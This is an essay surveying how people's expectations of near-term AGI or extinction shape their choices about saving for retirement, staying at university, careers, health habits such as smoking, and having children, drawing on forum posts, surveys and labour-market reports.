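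Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, made a similar choice during the Cold War. In the late 1950s he joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes his memoir on the "extremely generous retirement plan" that neither he nor his colleague Alain Enthoven joined, because they were in their late twenties and didn't believe they had a chance of collecting on it. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn’t Get to* tells the same story. Ellsberg died in 2023 at the age of 92, which was 27 years past the usual retirement age of 65.

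Mowshowitz describes RAND's employees in general as not paying into their pensions, but the passage Nielsen quotes mentions only two people, the youngest in their department. Ellsberg may have judged the odds of war correctly even though he lived a long life, since there were several close calls, and if one had ended in war nobody would now be telling the story. But a pension would matter only if there was no war, and he had turned down a generous one.

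Ordinary people seem to have reacted in the same way. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared twenty rich countries in the early 1980s. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect is suspiciously large, and twenty countries differ in many ways that a study can't fully allow for. But *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Russett and Slemrod, used telephone surveys of individuals from 1990 and also found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

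On 18 November 2026 Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked whether anyone on LessWrong had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on a bucket list because superintelligence now seemed closer. Neither of the first two people to reply had. StanislavKrym wrote that the prospect of a permanent underclass is a reason to try to stay out of it, or to stop it from forming, and not a reason to save less. StanislavKrym also saw no sense in hurrying through a bucket list unless ASI was going to take away something on it. (Extinction would take away everything on it, so this is no answer to Soares.)

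The other reply came from Ustice, who had lived through the panic over the year 2000 computer bug and was now trying to be more careful with money to get through whatever strangeness was coming. Ustice thought that even people who saw an 80% chance of being dead in two years "still need a plan for the other 20%", because if they survived, they would have their whole lives ahead of them.

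## Careers, study and health when timelines are short

People who agree on when AGI will come can still disagree about work. Some conclude that a career is no longer worth starting. Others want to start one immediately, before the chance is gone, and some keep working because they like what they do.

### Whether to study

A 19-year-old mathematics student who asked LessWrong *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* came close to concluding that planning a career is pointless. The student had planned to go into finance or data analysis but now saw that as "a dead end", betting that by graduation in 2027 an AGI would do the work faster, better and more cheaply. But instead of waiting for AGI, the student planned to qualify quickly for manual work that AI did not yet threaten.

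Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later dropped out. She told Forbes she was worried that she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to go back. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate someone's career, each year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career". In 2025, he thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation five or six.

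Other people change very little. When CyrilB (2025) asked the EA Forum *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, a university teacher replied that they saw a high risk but loved their job, spent time with their family and had nothing they needed to do before they died.

These people differ over how soon wages will fall and whether effort now can still change anything. Doing nothing makes sense only if wages disappear before any training pays off and nothing a person does in the meantime affects what they get afterwards. Jurković also expects wages to disappear soon, but he values the remaining years of work more because of it. Blair's choice depends on her work having some chance of preventing the disaster, and hardly at all on wages. Without that chance, she might as well have stayed at MIT. The teacher's choice doesn't depend on a forecast, because the job is already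 worth doing.

A made-up example shows how sure a student would have to be that wages will soon vanish for skipping a degree to make sense. Suppose a school-leaver can earn $40,000 a year now, or $65,000 a year after a four-year degree that costs $10,000 a year. Fees and lost wages come to $200,000, so the degree takes eight years of work to pay for itself. Suppose also that wages either vanish at graduation or last until the student is 64, and that money a year from now counts for 5% less than money today. Starting the degree is then worthwhile unless the student is more than about 50% sure that wages will vanish. For someone with one year left, the threshold is about 89%, because most of the fees and lost wages are in the past and nearly all of the benefit is still to come. A forecast that justifies not starting a degree may therefore not justify quitting one.

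A commenter on the EA Forum post *How do I plan my life* strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The commenter also suspected that AI might make a degree more valuable as a signal to employers. That seems plausible, since employers can learn little from a well-written application once AI can write one for anybody.

None of this helps someone who stays at home. In the example, someone who spends five years without work earns $200,000 less than they would have in the $40,000 job. If wages are about to disappear, they will never have another chance to earn that money.

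People may also keep earning wages after AI that could replace them arrives. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will be followed in less than four years by AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so in most of the futures he predicts, superhuman AI arrives while employers are still adopting earlier systems. A lawyer could still be earning a salary when ASI arrives, though perhaps not for long afterwards.

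### The missing white-collar jobs

The American labour market gives students some reason to worry. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing their jobs.

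The researchers are cautious about blaming AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so something else must have started the decline. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the untestable assumption that the old trend would have continued.

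Entry-level job advertisements are better evidence that AI plays some part. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of all postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Some of those industries may have overhired during the pandemic, which would weaken the comparison. Research on individual American companies has found that those adopting AI hire fewer junior staff. In Denmark, where early-career employment has also declined, companies using AI have mostly reorganised tasks without cutting their workforce. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, offers a broader explanation in *Class of 2026*, which finds that a low rate of hiring is a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

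Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, more than 95% of the expected white-collar jobs still exist. First jobs have become scarcer, though, and waiting makes them harder to get. A graduate who does nothing from 22 to 27 will then apply for junior posts with no experience and a five-year gap to explain, in the part of the market where AI seems to have reduced hiring most. Someone who already has a junior job has more reason than before to keep it.

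The evidence favours some careers over others. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts job growth mainly in healthcare, construction and management, and decline in office support, retail and transport. McKinsey thinks the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but about 85% of the growing jobs require credentials or certificates. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites another Burning Glass analysis suggesting that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. The mathematics student's plan to learn a trade therefore looks reasonable, but leaving university with no plan would mean competing for work without a degree or a trade qualification.

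Career advice about AI goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested that people learn to code, arguing that if AI wiped out demand for coding, "that will be the least of your worries". Employment in the American information sector, which includes software publishing, has since fallen by 8.5%, and programmers who can't find work in 2026 still have to pay rent. His more general advice, to take AI into account when choosing a new career but not to abandon an existing job yet, has held up better.

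The waiting view also assumes that government help will come as cash. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants governments to make full employment the priority and use the revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If governments take this approach, people waiting for a basic income may be offered jobs instead.

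### Health

In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on CBS that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show one another how firmly they believed AI would cure cancer. This would be an extreme example of "medicine will fix it", but there is very little evidence that it is happening. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, notes that Sankar cited no evidence. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, hopes the story is true but regrets that Sankar named nobody. Sankar also told the story to make a point, as an example of "mass psychosis" in Silicon Valley. The closest thing to support is a remark by Avi Schiffmann, the head of an AI start-up, in a Business Insider article about founders who smoke. Schiffmann said that by the time a smoker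 gets lung cancer, AI robots "are supposed to have cured that", but he is not an AI researcher and may have been joking.

Smoking would be unwise even with a cure for lung cancer on the way, because lung cancer accounts for less than a third of American deaths from smoking. Heart disease and other lung diseases cause most of the rest. Not everyone expects a cure, either. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, contrasts technology executives' promises with the view of David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who found AI "not particularly good" at problems in biology or chemistry. That was in March 2026, and models have improved since. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that even a superintelligence might not solve cancer in the way companies describe.

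A survival guide posted on the EA Forum is equally optimistic about the singularity, which it says could come within 5 to 20 years, but like Diamandis, it says people should make sure they live to see it. Most of its advice would suit anybody, such as driving less, keeping the phone out of reach in the car, getting vaccinated, controlling blood pressure and quitting smoking. It also recommends early treatment for mental illness, because it lists suicide among the main preventable causes of death.

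The guide's conclusion follows from the optimists' own premises. Suppose a 35-year-old believes that in 15 years AI will cure nearly everything, and that everyone alive then will live another 1,000 years. Suppose too that smoking until then adds one percentage point to the chance of dying first, which is probably too low for a heavy smoker. That shortens the smoker's expected life by 1% of 1,000 years, or ten years, which is roughly what a typical lifelong smoker loses today. Smoking is therefore about as bad an idea as it was before, because the cure prevents the later harm but an early death now takes away many more years. Dangerous driving becomes a far worse idea, because later cures can't help someone who has already died in a crash.

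Someone who expects extinction has a better excuse to smoke than an optimist does, because an early death would cost them only the few years before the end. A LessWrong commenter has made this argument about skydiving and motorcycling. Another commenter, who thought AGI might not change everything soon, advised people to save for retirement, "don't smoke, don't procrastinate about cryonics". (Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them.)

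Waiting for better medicine can be sensible for problems that are not dangerous. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Kaufman says he is a little more willing to live with wrist and other joint problems than he would be if he expected medicine to progress at its recent pace. The treatment he is postponing would bring discomfort now for a benefit later, and he can probably still have it if nothing better comes along. A commenter on the essay's EA Forum copy gave much the same reason as the survival guide for putting health first, then admitted to not living by it.

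### What people say they have changed

People on LessWrong and the EA Forum have described how short timelines changed their lives. These accounts cannot show how common such changes are, because their writers already read forums about AI risk, and people whose lives have gone on as usual have less reason to reply.

One EA Forum member sought counselling after their AI timeline shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compared the change to a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants helped. They are still saving for retirement, but they spend more freely, throw more parties for the people they love, donate only to work that reduces extinction risk, and are moving their career into AI. Someone else opted out of workplace pensions. A LessWrong user has been urging their parents to look after their health, and has warned their wife to expect frequent job changes until the idea of a job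 stops making sense. A commenter on *Live like you only have 10 years left* expected turmoil and was making use of commercial flights and mortgages while they were still available.

Most of these people are spending more on the present but giving up little that they couldn't get back. Someone with a job can earn back the money spent on a party. Missing a few years of pension contributions costs more, but a good salary can make up for that too. An abandoned degree or a nicotine addiction is harder to undo. A student who wants to work on AI safety can often take a year's leave and learn more about both AI and the job before deciding whether to drop out.

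Urgency makes this difference easier to overlook. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* warns that people who think they have very little time can come to regret spending money, having sex and drinking too much, and can miss opportunities that take longer to produce results. Salamon, in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, describes people who have put parts of normal life on hold because they regard AI as an emergency. Others feel they have to prove they are sincere. Mowshowitz says that other people repeatedly asking why you haven't burned your bridges is a "really bad reason" to do so.

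Keeping options open can also be a reason to avoid conventional plans. Kaufman thinks installing solar panels on his roof may have been a mistake despite the good return, because the money is now tied up. He also says he might prefer renting to owning if he did not already own a house.

Whether to have children is the hardest decision, because having them and waiting too long are both difficult or impossible to reverse. One LessWrong writer thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone within 20 years, gives himself about a 15% chance of raising children to adulthood, and does not expect to have any. A commenter replied that the writer was more than 90% likely to be able to raise a family if he tried. They disagreed mostly about AI, since the commenter put the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at about 1%.

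Other people would have children even if they shared the writer's forecast. The father of a small boy replied that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved their two years together, and that his son would prefer having lived to not having existed. Mowshowitz similarly says that he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". But a commenter on his post had decided against having children because they might die early.

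Another reader asked the LessWrong writer why he didn't wait for utopia and have children then. A woman of 33 who waited until 2040 would be 47. If ASI had not arrived by then, or had not produced medicine to restore her fertility, she would probably be too old to conceive without eggs frozen earlier. One EA Forum member and their wife both really wanted a second child, but put the plan on hold indefinitely in 2020 when their timelines suddenly shortened. If they had gone ahead then, the child could be at school by now.
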